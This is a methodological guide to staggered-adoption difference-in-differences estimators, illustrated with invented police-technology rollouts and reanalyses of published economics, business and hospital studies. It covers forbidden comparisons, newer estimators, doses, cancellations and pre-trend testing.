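| Early against late adopters, before the late ones adopt | (103 − 100) − (85 − 80) | −2 | 1/6 |
| Late against early adopters, after the early ones adopt | (88 − 85) − (100 − 103) | +6 | 1/6 |
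| Weighted average | | −2 | 1 |

The 101.5 is the early adopters' average over periods 2 and 3, and the other decimals are similar averages. Only the comparison in the last row is forbidden. It has just a sixth of the weight, but its estimate is far enough off to cancel a third of the total from the other three.

Each weight depends on the sizes of the two groups and on how evenly the comparison period is split between time with and without the system. When an adopter is compared with never-adopters, the weight is proportional to D̄(1 − D̄), where D̄ is the share of the study period in which the adopter has the system. This weight is largest for groups that adopt halfway through. Adding another year of data changes every adopter's D̄, so β can change even if the system's effects stay the same.

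In this design, the regression gives a weight of 1/2 to the true effect for the early adopters in period 2, 0 to their effect in period 3, and 1/2 to the effect for the late adopters. The largest effect, for the early adopters in period 3, therefore has no influence on the estimate. If the early adopters' thefts in period 3 had been 4 above what they would have been without the system, instead of 10 below, the regression would still return −2, even though the three effects (−2, +4 and −2) would average zero.

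De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose a measure of this risk. They scale the weights to average 1, then divide the absolute value of β by the weights' standard deviation. The result is the smallest standard deviation of the true effects at which the true average could be zero despite the estimate. Here it is 2 ÷ 0.71, or about 2.8. The true effects in the example have a standard deviation of 3.8, so the estimate of −2 is not reliable evidence that the system works. An analyst who didn't know the true effects would have to judge whether a standard deviation of 2.8 was plausible.

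A larger group of never-adopters helps only up to a point. With ten times as many never-adopters as cities in each adopting group, the regression estimate is −3.7, and adding more would never take it beyond −4. At that limit the forbidden comparison has no weight, and the regression gives the early adopters' average effect of −6 the same weight as the late adopters' −2, even though the early adopters had the system for twice as long.

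Goodman-Bacon finds a similar shortfall in a well-known study of American divorce law. The regression suggests that laws allowing one spouse to end a marriage led to about 3 fewer suicides a year per million women. But the effect grew over time, and the average reduction after reform is closer to 5. More than a third of the weight in the regression's estimate came from comparing states that reformed at different times, and the rest from comparing reforming states with those that did not reform during the study.

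### When the regression is safe

If every adopter starts on the same date and some jurisdictions never adopt, there are no forbidden comparisons, and the regression gives the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. For example, one purchase might switch a system on in forty cities in the same month.

The regression is also safe if the effect appears in full at adoption and is the same everywhere. If the effect is constant over time but differs between places, Goodman-Bacon shows that β is still an average with no negative weights, although groups that adopt near the middle of the study get more weight than their size justifies. Constant effects seem unlikely for most police technology, because officers learn to use a tool, thieves learn to avoid it, and the supplier keeps updating it.

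When the effects are equal, a single coefficient is the better choice because it uses all the data and is therefore more precise. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Arora and Wagle, 2026) proposes a method that uses the data to identify which effects are similar enough to combine. Combining them all into one coefficient was adequate in only one of the paper's two applications.

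Choosing the order of adoption by lottery only partly solves the problem. When timing is as good as random, the regression's estimate, averaged over all the orders the lottery could have produced, gives no effect a negative weight. This result holds when effects differ from place to place, but not when they grow with use. Suppose the two adopting groups in the first example had drawn lots, and each would have an effect of −2 in its first period and −10 in its second. The regression would return +2 whichever group went first. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial therefore also has to allow for growing effects.

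The weights depend only on the adoption dates, the group sizes and the periods that the data cover. An evaluator can therefore calculate them before seeing any outcomes and, if necessary, choose another method without being suspected of picking the most flattering result. The regression can mislead even when no weights are negative, as the estimate of −2 shows.

### How often it matters in published research

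Three recent studies have tested published research for this problem by running the original regression on the same data as newer methods that leave out forbidden comparisons. One of these methods, DiD-averaging, estimates each cohort's effect separately and averages the results. Another, imputation, uses data from places without the system to predict what each adopter would have recorded had it not adopted.

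Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to search 16,094 records from ten economics journals and rerun the analyses. This produced 1,430 specifications (versions of an analysis, such as the same regression for a different outcome) from 116 papers. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same protocol to 355 specifications from 40 papers in two business journals. Both left out results that rested on only a few clusters of data, so the comparisons cover fewer papers:

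| | Economics, DiD-averaging | Economics, imputation | Business, DiD-averaging | Business, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 90 | 97 | 28 | 29 |
| Correlation with the regression's estimates | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Estimate changes sign | 14.9% | 12.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |
| Sign changes and the difference is significant | 3.9% | 2.8% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Chance of a significant regression result with the wrong sign | 2.4% | 0.7% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
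| Standard error relative to the regression's | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.61 | 1.30 |

The "wrong sign" row comes from a statistical model that separates real disagreement from noise. Many sign changes are noise, because an estimate close to zero can easily come out positive or negative. Hull's comparisons also include estimates for the periods before adoption, when the true effect should be zero. Without those estimates, the rates of sign change in economics fall to 12.3% and 8.2%.

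The economics results are reassuring about the direction of effects because negative weights were usually small. In the median specification, they applied to about 8% of the adopters' observations and made up only 1.4% of the total weight. The newer methods are also less precise, especially DiD-averaging, whose standard errors were 40% larger on average.

The results are less reassuring about the size of effects. The regression's estimate of −2 in the example with never-adopters would count as agreeing with the true effect of −4.67, and so would the divorce study's 3 against 5. A city deciding whether its cameras are worth the money needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction.

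Published economics papers may also have this problem less often than other evaluations do. The rate at which DiD-averaging reversed the regression's sign was 16 percentage points lower in papers from 2021 onwards, after the problem became widely known. Hull thinks greater awareness is a plausible reason, though other robustness checks also became more common. A supplier's report or a police department's own evaluation may not have had similar scrutiny.

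Findings in political science are similar to those in economics. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, reanalysed 49 studies with six newer methods. In three of the studies, at least one method reversed the sign, and in one of those the reversed estimate was statistically significant. They consider violations of parallel trends and low statistical power bigger threats than these sign reversals.

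The disagreement in business research is concentrated in certain designs. About 85% of the comparisons came from unbalanced panels, in which some units are missing in some periods. In these panels, the regression's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with those from DiD-averaging and 0.55 with those from imputation, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 in the rest of the sample. In designs where every unit eventually adopted, the correlations were 0.33 and −0.05, although these came from only five papers. A few papers also strongly affect the overall results. When Proserpio left out one paper at a time, the estimated chance that imputation and the regression truly differ in sign ranged from 13% to 33%.

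Gaps in the data are probably not the whole explanation, because the correlations in economics were still 0.88 and 0.91 in unbalanced panels. Proserpio suspects that gaps in business data tend to accompany other problems, such as a lack of never-adopters or units that leave because of their performance.

### What this means for police data

Police data look more like the business sample in this respect, because the agencies that report to the FBI change from year to year. Neither reanalysis tested police data, so the error rates may not apply there, but the example shows how gaps in the data can cause harm.

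Suppose the never-adopters in the three-group example stop reporting after period 2. The regression's estimate goes from −2 to +1.2, and a useful system again appears to increase theft. Never-adopters limit this bias only in the periods when they report, and they matter most late in the study, when few other jurisdictions are still without the system. Tabulating how many agencies in each group reported in each period is therefore worthwhile, because an overall reporting rate of 90% could hide the loss of most of the useful comparisons in the final year.

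Missing reports can also bias the newer methods, sometimes in cases where the regression does well. Suppose a comparison group has five large agencies with 100 thefts each and five small ones with 20 each, an average of 60. Thefts stay the same the next year, but two of the large agencies fail to report, so the average of the remaining eight is 50. If the adopters' average falls from 60 to 55, a method that averages whichever agencies report will estimate an effect of −5 − (−10) = +5. The regression uses the change within each agency and correctly estimates −5.

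Software packages handle missing data differently. According to Proserpio, the standard R package for averaging difference-in-differences estimates by default drops every unit that is missing in any period, while a Stata counterpart keeps a unit in a comparison if it appears in both of the periods being compared. A third option uses whichever units are present. On one set of business data, the R default left no adopters. On another, two of these rules gave estimates with opposite signs. A report on police technology should state which rule it used, and an analyst should try at least one other.

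Limiting the analysis to agencies that reported in every period keeps the averages from shifting as agencies enter and leave the data. It also allows the use of Goodman-Bacon's decomposition, which requires complete data. But if small agencies have more gaps in their reporting, the result will mostly describe large ones.

Agencies that had the technology before the data begin never switch from 0 to 1, so the regression can use them only as comparisons, and every such comparison is forbidden. In Hull's sample, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such units was associated with a 7.3-point higher rate of sign changes under DiD-averaging. The problem is especially relevant to plate readers, which were already common among large American agencies by 2019. An analyst who starts the data in 2020 and keeps those agencies in the regression would largely be comparing new adopters with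 old ones.

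## Estimators for staggered adoption

Economists have proposed several replacements for the standard regression. All of them avoid forbidden comparisons by measuring an adopter's change only against places that do not yet have the system. They differ in which of those places they use, how much of the past they use as the baseline, and how they average the results. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the shared logic "forward engineering". The analyst first states the effect of interest and the assumptions needed to identify it from the data, then chooses a formula. People who ran the standard regression often chose the formula first and worked out later what its coefficient meant.

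### One clean comparison per cohort and period

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate each cohort-period effect separately:

ATT(g,t) = E[Yₜ − Yₛ | G = g] − E[Yₜ − Yₛ | no system by period t], where s = g − 1

The baseline s is the last period before the cohort adopted, so this is the calculation already used for the invented rollout of 2023 and 2024. Hull calls this method DiD-averaging.

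In the three-group example, the early adopters had 100, 103 and 100 thefts, the late adopters 80, 85 and 88, and the never-adopters 60, 65 and 70:

| Effect | Cohort's change | Comparison's change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, period 2 | 103 − 100 = +3 | Late and never-adopters, both +5 | −2 |
| Early adopters, period 3 | 100 − 100 = 0 | Never-adopters, 70 − 60 = +10 | −10 |
| Late adopters, period 3 | 88 − 85 = +3 | Never-adopters, 70 − 65 = +5 | −2 |

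These are the true effects. The regression gave a single −2 for the same data.

The analyst can compare adopters with never-adopters only, or also with places that have not adopted yet. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie, 2025) shows that the choice depends on which version of parallel trends is credible. If the analyst can defend only the assumption that, without the system, outcomes for adopters and never-adopters would have moved in parallel after adoption, then never-adopters are the only valid comparison and the last period before adoption is the only valid baseline. If outcomes in all groups would have moved in parallel in every period, any place still without the system can serve as a comparison and any period before adoption as a baseline, which gives the analyst more data to use.

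The method can also adjust for differences in city characteristics. In the earlier example, large cities made up 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters. Callaway and Sant'Anna weight each comparison city by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of adopters among cities of its kind. If the two groups are equally big, p is 0.8 for large cities and 0.2 for small ones, so the weights are 4 and 0.25. Large cities then count for 20% × 4 = 80% of the comparison group and small ones for 80% × 0.25 = 20%, which matches the adopters' mix. Alternatively, a regression fitted to the comparison cities can predict, from each adopter's characteristics, how it would have changed without adoption. A "doubly robust" version combines the weights and the predictions. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*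 that its estimate is right in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right.

These estimators do not fix a bad comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to American states that raised their minimum wages between 2001 and 2007. They found that teenage employment fell relative to other states, though by slightly less after they adjusted for the states' characteristics. A standard regression with separate year effects for each region found no fall. But their test rejected parallel trends even after the adjustment, so they advise caution about their result.

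### Several correct averages

A city council will usually want one number, and the three effects support several:

| What counts equally | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every period of use by every adopter | (−2 − 10 − 2) ÷ 3 | −4.67 |
| Each cohort | (−6 − 2) ÷ 2 | −4 |
| Adopters in their first period of use | (−2 − 2) ÷ 2 | −2 |
| Adopters in their second period of use | −10, early adopters only | −10 |
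| Each length of use | (−2 − 10) ÷ 2 | −6 |

Someone adding up the thefts prevented so far needs −4.67, because multiplying it by the number of periods of use gives the total. The −4 describes a typical adopter, since the two cohorts are the same size here. A buyer who expects to keep the system for years will care most about the −10, but that estimate comes only from the early adopters.

Based on the weights Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues describe, the overall average here would be −4 with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, −6 with Sun and Abraham's, and −4.67 with two-stage difference-in-differences. Three analysts could therefore agree on every underlying effect and still report different overall averages, so a report should state which average it uses.

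Averages by length of use, which economists plot as an "event study", can mislead when they cover different cohorts. Suppose the early adopters' effect had been −10 in both periods and the late adopters' −2. The average would be −6 in the first period of use and −10 in the second, because the second average leaves out the late adopters. The system would appear to improve with practice, although no city's effect changed. Plotting only cohorts that the data cover at every length of use shown avoids this problem.

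### The same comparisons in other forms

Sun and Abraham start from the old regression and replace its one coefficient with many:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ δ(g,ℓ) × 1[Gᵢ = g and t − g = ℓ] + εᵢₜ

Here ℓ is the number of periods since adoption, and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every adopting cohort and every ℓ except −1, the baseline. Each δ(g,ℓ) is the effect on cohort g after ℓ periods, and the analyst averages these effects across cohorts, weighting by cohort size. The comparison group is the never-adopters or, if there are none, the last cohort to adopt, with the periods after its adoption left out. In the example, the coefficients are again −2, −10 and −2. Without adjustment for characteristics, the method is equivalent to Callaway and Sant'Anna's with never-adopters as the comparison. It is convenient because it is an ordinary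 regression. It does not use later adopters as comparisons, except for the last cohort when there are no never-adopters, and this can greatly reduce precision where never-adopters are scarce.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille work one jurisdiction at a time. De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025), in *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs*, give the formula for a jurisdiction i in its ℓ-th period of use, counting the first as 1:

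DID(i,ℓ) = i's change since its last period without the system − the average change over the same periods among places that have not yet switched

For a simple rollout, this estimator matches Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with not-yet-adopters included in the comparison group. An earlier version covers only the first period of use, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), so in the example it would return −2 and leave out the −10. The newer version is most useful for systems that come in different amounts or that cities switch off.

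A stacked comparison reaches the same goal by rearranging the data. The analyst chooses a window, such as the period before adoption and the first period of use, and builds a dataset for each cohort from that cohort and the places that lack the system throughout the window. The early adopters' dataset covers periods 1 and 2 and uses the late and never-adopters as comparisons. The late adopters' dataset covers periods 2 and 3 and uses only the never-adopters. Both datasets give an estimate of −2. A regression on the combined data, with separate constants for each dataset, then averages the two estimates.

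The stacked regression weights each dataset by adopters × comparisons ÷ total, so its estimate can differ from the average effect across adopters. With groups of equal size, the weights are 1 × 2 ÷ 3 for the early adopters and 1 × 1 ÷ 2 for the late ones, or 57% and 43% of the total. If their effects had been −2 and −9, the true average would be −5.5, but the regression would return −5. Reweighting the datasets by the number of adopters fixes this. The choice of window also matters, because extending it to the second period of use would remove the late adopters, whose data end after their first.

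### Imputation

Borusyak and colleagues estimate the missing counterfactuals directly:

1. Fit the jurisdiction and period constants, αᵢ and λₜ, using only observations without the system.
2. For each adopter in each period of use, subtract the fitted counterfactual from the recorded outcome: τᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ − (αᵢ + λₜ).
3. Average the differences with whatever weights suit the question.

The example has six observations without the system. Fitting the model to them gives constants of 100, 80 and 60 for the three groups and 0, 5 and 10 for the three periods. The counterfactuals are therefore 105 and 110 for the early adopters and 90 for the late ones. Subtracting these from the recorded 103, 100 and 88 again gives effects of −2, −10 and −2.

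The methods agree because the invented data contain no noise. With real data, imputation is usually more precise because its baseline uses every earlier period. Suppose each city's monthly thefts vary randomly around a steady level. The variance of a change measured from a single month is twice the monthly variance, but measured from the average of twelve months it is only 1 + 1/12 times the monthly variance. The single-month baseline therefore gives a standard error about 36% larger, since √(2 ÷ 1.083) is 1.36.

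The longer baseline dilutes a chance spike in thefts just before adoption, but if thefts have permanently moved to a new level, the last month before adoption is the better baseline. Imputation also assumes parallel trends throughout the earlier years, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna's method with never-adopters assumes them only after adoption.

### What the safer comparisons cost

Borusyak and colleagues prove that imputation is the most precise method of its kind when random disturbances are equally large everywhere and unrelated over time. In their simulations under those conditions, rival estimators' errors varied 1.3 to 3.6 times as much, and imputation largely kept its advantage when they relaxed those conditions. In their study of American tax rebates, the confidence intervals were about 50% longer with de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method than with imputation, and 2 to 3.5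 times as long with Sun and Abraham's.

The gap is smaller in published research. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the 40% larger standard errors of DiD-averaging in Hull's economics papers takes nearly twice as many jurisdictions (1.4² = 1.96). Offsetting imputation's 9% increase takes about a fifth more. The average increases were larger in the business papers, but Proserpio also reports medians of 36% and 11%, so a minority of studies account for most of the increase.

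Some of this loss of precision may be avoidable. Chen and colleagues argue that Borusyak and colleagues' conditions are hard to justify, because one month's thefts are usually related to the next month's. Their own estimator uses the data to weight each baseline period and comparison group by how informative it is. In simulations based on real data, precision often improved by more than 40%. In a study of hospital stays and medical bills, other methods would often have needed at least 30% more people to match its precision. The method is new, and most of its gain depends on the stronger version of parallel trends.

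### Synthetic difference-in-differences

All the methods so far assume that adopters and comparison jurisdictions, perhaps after adjustment, would have moved in parallel. Synthetic difference-in-differences instead looks for a weighted mix of comparison jurisdictions that did move in parallel with the adopters before adoption. Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026), in *Small Samples and Short Panels*, describe two sets of weights. Jurisdiction weights ωᵢ favour places whose earlier trend resembles the adopters'. Period weights vₜ favour earlier periods that resemble the period after adoption. The analyst then runs the familiar regression with both, choosing the constants and the effect τ to minimize

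Σ ωᵢvₜ(Yᵢₜ − αᵢ − λₜ − τDᵢₜ)²

Suppose an adopter had 100, 106 and 112 thefts in the three periods before adoption and 113 in the period after. City X stayed at 60 throughout, and city Y rose from 80 to 88, 96 and then 104. An ordinary difference-in-differences that weights both cities equally compares averages before and after adoption. The adopter's average rose by 7 and the comparison cities' by 8, so the estimate is −1. A weighted average of one-quarter X and three-quarters Y rose by 6 each period, as the adopter did before adoption. Using it as the comparison puts the counterfactual at 118 and the effect at −5. Published software also discourages very uneven weights, so its estimate here would lie between −1 and −5.

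The method needs more data. Its theory assumes many earlier periods and many comparison jurisdictions, with far more comparison jurisdictions than adopters. Stewart and colleagues simulated much smaller studies, including some with six comparison cities and five earlier periods. The bias was moderate, and the confidence intervals became reliable with at least 25 comparison cities for a single adopter, or 10 for six adopters. The standard errors from the R package they used were far too small until they applied a correction.

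Those simulations covered only adopters that start at the same time. In a staggered rollout, an analyst can run the method once for each cohort against the never-adopters and average the results. A related method, partially pooled synthetic controls, builds a separate comparison for each adopter while also matching the adopters' average.

### When nobody is left to compare with

Shenzhen Longgang Central Hospital has a system that uses a language model to search test results and notes for patients who need another department's attention. Case managers review the list and call patients back. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Powered Precision Patient Tracking System for Interdepartmental Patient Identification and Recall*, used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to test whether it increased the number of outpatients in nine departments. They had 21 months of data, from January 2025 to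 September 2026, but all nine departments had adopted by October 2025:

| Month | Departments with the system | Departments left to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2 | 7 |
| April to June | 4 | 5 |
| July | 5 | 4 |
| August | 6 | 3 |
| September | 7 | 2 |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 9 | 0 |

The hospital recorded 140 department-months of use, but only 32 have a valid comparison. Those 32 yield 19 cohort-period effects. The infectious diseases and nephrology departments, which adopted last, have no estimated effect. The estimate of the effect after six months comes from comparing two surgical departments with infectious diseases and nephrology.

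The estimated change was −2.5% (95% interval −11.2% to 7.0%). The system's records show that 9,525 patients came back after a recall, though some would have returned anyway. Even if the recalls had caused every return, the gain would have been only about 68 patients per department per month, or about 3% of the average of roughly 2,100. That is well inside the interval, so the study could not have detected it.

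Switching estimators would not recover the final year. Borusyak and colleagues prove that any linear method that is unbiased and lets effects vary freely amounts to imputing the counterfactual in some way, and after September 2025 there is nothing to impute it from. Chen and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to drop all data from the date the last cohort adopts and treat that cohort as the never-adopters. Estimating effects after that date requires an assumption about them, for example that they stop changing after six months. A hospital that still controls its rollout can avoid the problem by delaying adoption in several departments.

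If every jurisdiction adopts, a regression with a coefficient for every period before and after adoption fits a flat path of effects and a steadily rising one equally well. Time since adoption is the current date minus the adoption date, so the jurisdiction and period constants can absorb any straight line added to the path. The plot can hide this problem because its shape depends on which coefficients the analyst drops. Borusyak and colleagues found that the estimated path of the tax rebate's effects was very sensitive to that choice.

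### Counts and percentages

Median monthly patient volume in the Shenzhen departments ranged from 156 in cardiothoracic surgery to 4,226 in general surgery. Liao and colleagues therefore took logarithms so that equal percentage changes would count equally. Their estimated effect of −0.0256 on the log scale is a change of 100 × (e^−0.0256 − 1), or −2.5%. When they reran the analysis in plain counts, they estimated an increase of 57 patients a month, with an interval from −404 to +517. Neither result differs significantly from zero, so the change of sign may be noise. The sign can also change for a real reason, because the largest departments dominate an average of counts, while an average of logs weights every department equally.

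Logarithms fail for small towns, since zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every count is a common fix but a poor one. A town that goes from one theft to none then shows a fall of 50%, and a town that goes from 100 to none a fall of 99%, when both lost all their thefts. A better way is to add the towns' thefts together, as with percentages, and assume that without the system the adopters' total would have changed in the same proportion as the comparison towns' total:

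counterfactual = adopters' total before × (comparisons' total after ÷ comparisons' total before)

If thefts fall from 400 to 300 across the adopting towns and from 500 to 450 across the comparison towns, the counterfactual is 400 × 0.9 = 360. The system prevented 60 thefts, or 17%. An analyst can repeat this calculation for each cohort and period, as with averages. Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, gives the same answer if it has a separate coefficient for each cohort and period. If it has only a single adoption indicator, it makes forbidden comparisons, as the ordinary regression does.

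### Doses

Cities rarely buy the same amount of a technology. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, start with the easier question, which is what a city's actual amount, or dose, achieved compared with having none. An invented example uses plate-reader cameras per 100 officers:

| Cameras per 100 officers | Change in thefts a month | Effect compared with none |
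|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | |
| 10 | −8 | −5 |
| 30 | −15 | −12 |

Ordinary parallel trends is enough for the last column, but not for the claim that going from 10 cameras to 30 prevents another 7 thefts. That claim requires that the heavy buyers would have prevented only 5 thefts with 10 cameras. If they have more main roads and would have prevented 9, then the extra 20 cameras prevented only 3 thefts, and the other 4 reflect a difference between the cities. Callaway and colleagues call the required assumption "strong" parallel trends, and the usual checks on earlier trends cannot test it. Any advice to a city that is thinking of buying more cameras relies on this assumption.

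The common shortcut is to regress the outcome on the dose multiplied by an indicator for the period after adoption. This regression gives most weight to doses near the average and little to the extremes, so it can mislead if, for instance, installing only a few cameras has no effect.

When doses change over time, de Chaisemartin and colleagues compare cities that started with the same dose and divide the total effect by the total extra dose. Suppose a city goes from 0 to 20 cameras per 100 officers in the first year and to 40 in the second. Relative to cities that stayed at 0, its monthly thefts are down by 6 in the first year and 12 in the second. The effect is (6 + 12) ÷ (20 + 40), or 0.3 fewer thefts a month for each extra camera per 100 officers. This figure suits a cost–benefit calculation because the city pays for each camera each year.

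### Systems that cities switch off

With three periods and no adopters in the first, a city can follow four paths: never adopt, adopt in period 2 and continue, adopt in period 3, or adopt in period 2 and stop in period 3. If many cities followed each path, an analyst could estimate a separate effect for each one. Usually there are too many paths and too few cities to do this, and Baker and colleagues describe the available simplifications.

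One approach is to assume that a system has no effect after it is switched off, so cities that have cancelled can immediately serve as comparisons. If cameras prevent 10 thefts a month while they are on and 4 a month for a year after their removal, comparing current users with recent cancellers gives 10 − 4 = 6, which is too low. A weaker assumption allows the effect to last for a set number of periods after the system is switched off.

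De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille avoid the assumption by counting every city as an adopter from its first use, which gave −6 in the earlier example with four cancellations. If those four cities cancelled after a year, the average city had used the system for 1.6 years by the end of the second year, so the effect per year of use is −6 ÷ 1.6 = −3.75. Baker and colleagues note that such summaries can be hard to interpret, and this one matches neither the −10 in the cities that kept the system nor the zero in those that cancelled. The −6 is more useful to a city about to sign a contract it might later cancel.

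The same approach can also use cities that had the technology before the data begin, which the old regression misused. The analyst compares cities that cancelled the technology with cities that kept it. If thefts rise by 6 a month in the first group relative to the second, the technology was preventing about 6 a month. This works only if thefts would have followed the same trend in both groups had every city kept the technology. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) stresses that the analyst must compare only cities that began with the same amount of the technology.

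### Choosing an estimator

Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated rollouts with 30, 50 or 100 clusters, such as clinics, over five periods. Every cluster eventually adopted. With 30 clusters, all the methods tended to produce confidence intervals that were too narrow, but they improved with more clusters. In small samples, the doubly robust version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method did best for individual cohort-period effects, and Sun and Abraham's did best for a single overall effect. The two-way Mundlak regression, which estimates a separate effect for each cohort and period, was the most accurate on average, but with 30 clusters its 95% intervals contained the true cohort-period effects only 60% to 85% of the time.

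Two-stage difference-in-differences did badly in the same simulations, which is surprising because it is closely related to imputation. It probably did badly because the influence of the simulated characteristics, such as age, on the outcome grew over time, while the researchers' version of the method assumed it was constant. Analysts using imputation should let the influence of such characteristics vary by period.

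The choice of estimator mattered less on real data. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues also studied a Hawaiian insurer's new way of paying doctors, using data on 144,523 patients and 304 providers. Every method estimated a reduction of 0.1 to 0.2 primary care visits per patient per year in the first cohort's first year. The methods differed mainly in the width of their intervals.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main caution |
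|---|---|---|
| One adoption date and some never-adopters | Standard regression | Only safe while the date is the same for all |
| Staggered dates, with trends parallel for years beforehand | Imputation | Old divergences in trend distort the baseline |
| Staggered dates, with doubts about earlier years | Callaway–Sant'Anna with never-adopters | Wider intervals |
| Few never-adopters, and late dates set by administrative factors | Callaway–Sant'Anna with not-yet-adopters | Late adopters may be reacting to crime |
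| About 30 jurisdictions | Doubly robust Callaway–Sant'Anna, or Sun–Abraham for one overall effect | Intervals probably too narrow |
| Adopters on a different trend, with a long history and many comparisons | Synthetic difference-in-differences, cohort by cohort | Unreliable intervals with few comparisons |
| Everyone adopts | Any of the staggered methods, up to the last adoption date | No estimate after that date |
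| Many small towns, some with zero thefts | Ratios of totals, or Poisson regression by cohort and period | Assumes equal proportional change |
| Different amounts bought | Effect of each amount compared with none | Comparing amounts needs strong parallel trends |
| Some cities cancel | De Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille, counted from first use | The effect per year of use can be hard to interpret |

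## Checking the assumption and the precision

Every estimator in the previous section depends on parallel trends. An analyst can never confirm that assumption from the data, but can look for signs that it is wrong and calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate may be too noisy to use. The amount of noise depends mainly on how many jurisdictions adopted and how many events they recorded.

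### The event-study plot

An event-study plot shows one estimate for each period before and after adoption, with a bar for its confidence interval. Suppose the early adopters in the three-group example had a longer history. Measured from the last period before adoption, their thefts relative to the comparison group might look like this:

| Periods since adoption | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
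| Estimate | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0 (baseline) | −2 | −10 |

Nobody had the system in the first four columns, so those estimates should be near zero if the two groups were moving together. A slope among them is a pre-trend, like the rise in arrests that began before the plate readers went live in Mourtgos and Adams's study. Analysts usually test for one by checking whether any earlier estimate differs significantly from zero. With ten independent estimates, at least one would do so by chance about 40% of the time, so a joint test is better.

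An event-study plot can seem to bend at adoption even when the system has no effect. Suppose a system does nothing to reduce thefts, and thefts among its adopters rise by 1 per period relative to the comparison group, both before and after adoption. Measured from a single baseline, the estimates are −3, −2, −1, 0 and then 1, 2, 3, which form a straight line through the adoption date. Some newer software measures each pre-adoption estimate from the period just before it, so the same data give 1, 1, 1 and then 1, 2, 3, and the line seems to bend upwards at adoption. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, warns against reading the newer plots by the old visual rules. Using one baseline throughout avoids the problem.

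### Why passing the test proves little

The pre-trend test is usually no more sensitive than the estimate it is meant to check. Suppose thefts in adopting cities are falling by 4 a year relative to comparison cities, and the system has no effect. The gap one year before the baseline is as large as the gap one year after it. If the data are so noisy that the test detects the earlier gap only half the time, the analyst will also report a significant effect of the system about half the time, when that should happen only one time in 20.

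Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured how much bias the usual test for pre-trends can miss in published work. He found 70 papers with an event-study plot in three leading economics journals and could use the data from 12. For each one, he simulated a steady drift from parallel trends that the test would catch half the time. In the worst case, the drift produced a bias larger than the published effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Even drifts that the test would catch 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the published effect. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

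A large sample does not remove the problem. In simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a test with 1,000 units detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs, and few studies of police technology have 1,000 agencies. A longer history helps more. A post on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues that parallel movement over ten earlier periods is reassuring partly because the groups had more chances to diverge. But parallel movement years earlier offers little reassurance if cities buy the technology because of something that has just happened.

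Selecting the studies that pass the test can also make the bias worse, because the baseline period enters both the pre-trend and the estimated effect. Here is the same drift with and without a chance rise in the baseline year:

| Adopters' thefts relative to comparisons | Year before baseline | Baseline | First year of use | Pre-trend estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift, no noise | 104 | 100 | 96 | +4 | −4 |
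| Baseline 3 too high by chance | 104 | 103 | 96 | +1 | −7 |

The second study is more likely to pass the test, and its error is larger. In Roth's simulations, selecting studies that pass the test added up to 48% to the bias in the average effect and up to 103% to the bias in the first period of use. He proves that this selection always worsens the bias when the groups keep diverging in one direction and the estimates are equally noisy.

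A journal or funder that accepts only designs that pass the test may therefore gain very little. Suppose half of studies have a drift, and the test passes 95% of the sound studies and 50% of the drifting ones. About 34% of the studies that pass have a drift. If selection makes the bias in those studies 48% worse, the average bias among accepted studies is 0.34 × 1.48, or about half the bias that the drift alone would cause. Accepting every study would give about the same average.

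The test still has some value. If trends are parallel, passing it does not bias the estimate, and a large, clear pre-trend is a good reason to abandon a design. Borusyak and colleagues propose a version that uses only observations without the system, which avoids the distortion if disturbances are equally large everywhere and unrelated over time.

### Requiring evidence that the pre-trend is small

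A stricter approach requires the analyst to show that any pre-trend is negligible. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) develops tests of this kind. Suppose the estimated pre-trend is −1 theft a month, with a standard error of 2, and the estimated effect is −4. The design passes the usual test, since chance could easily produce an estimate of −1. But the 90% interval for the pre-trend runs from −4.3 to +2.3, so the data can't rule out a pre-trend as large as the effect. If the analyst had decided beforehand to tolerate a pre-trend of at most 2 in either direction, the design would fail the equivalence test.

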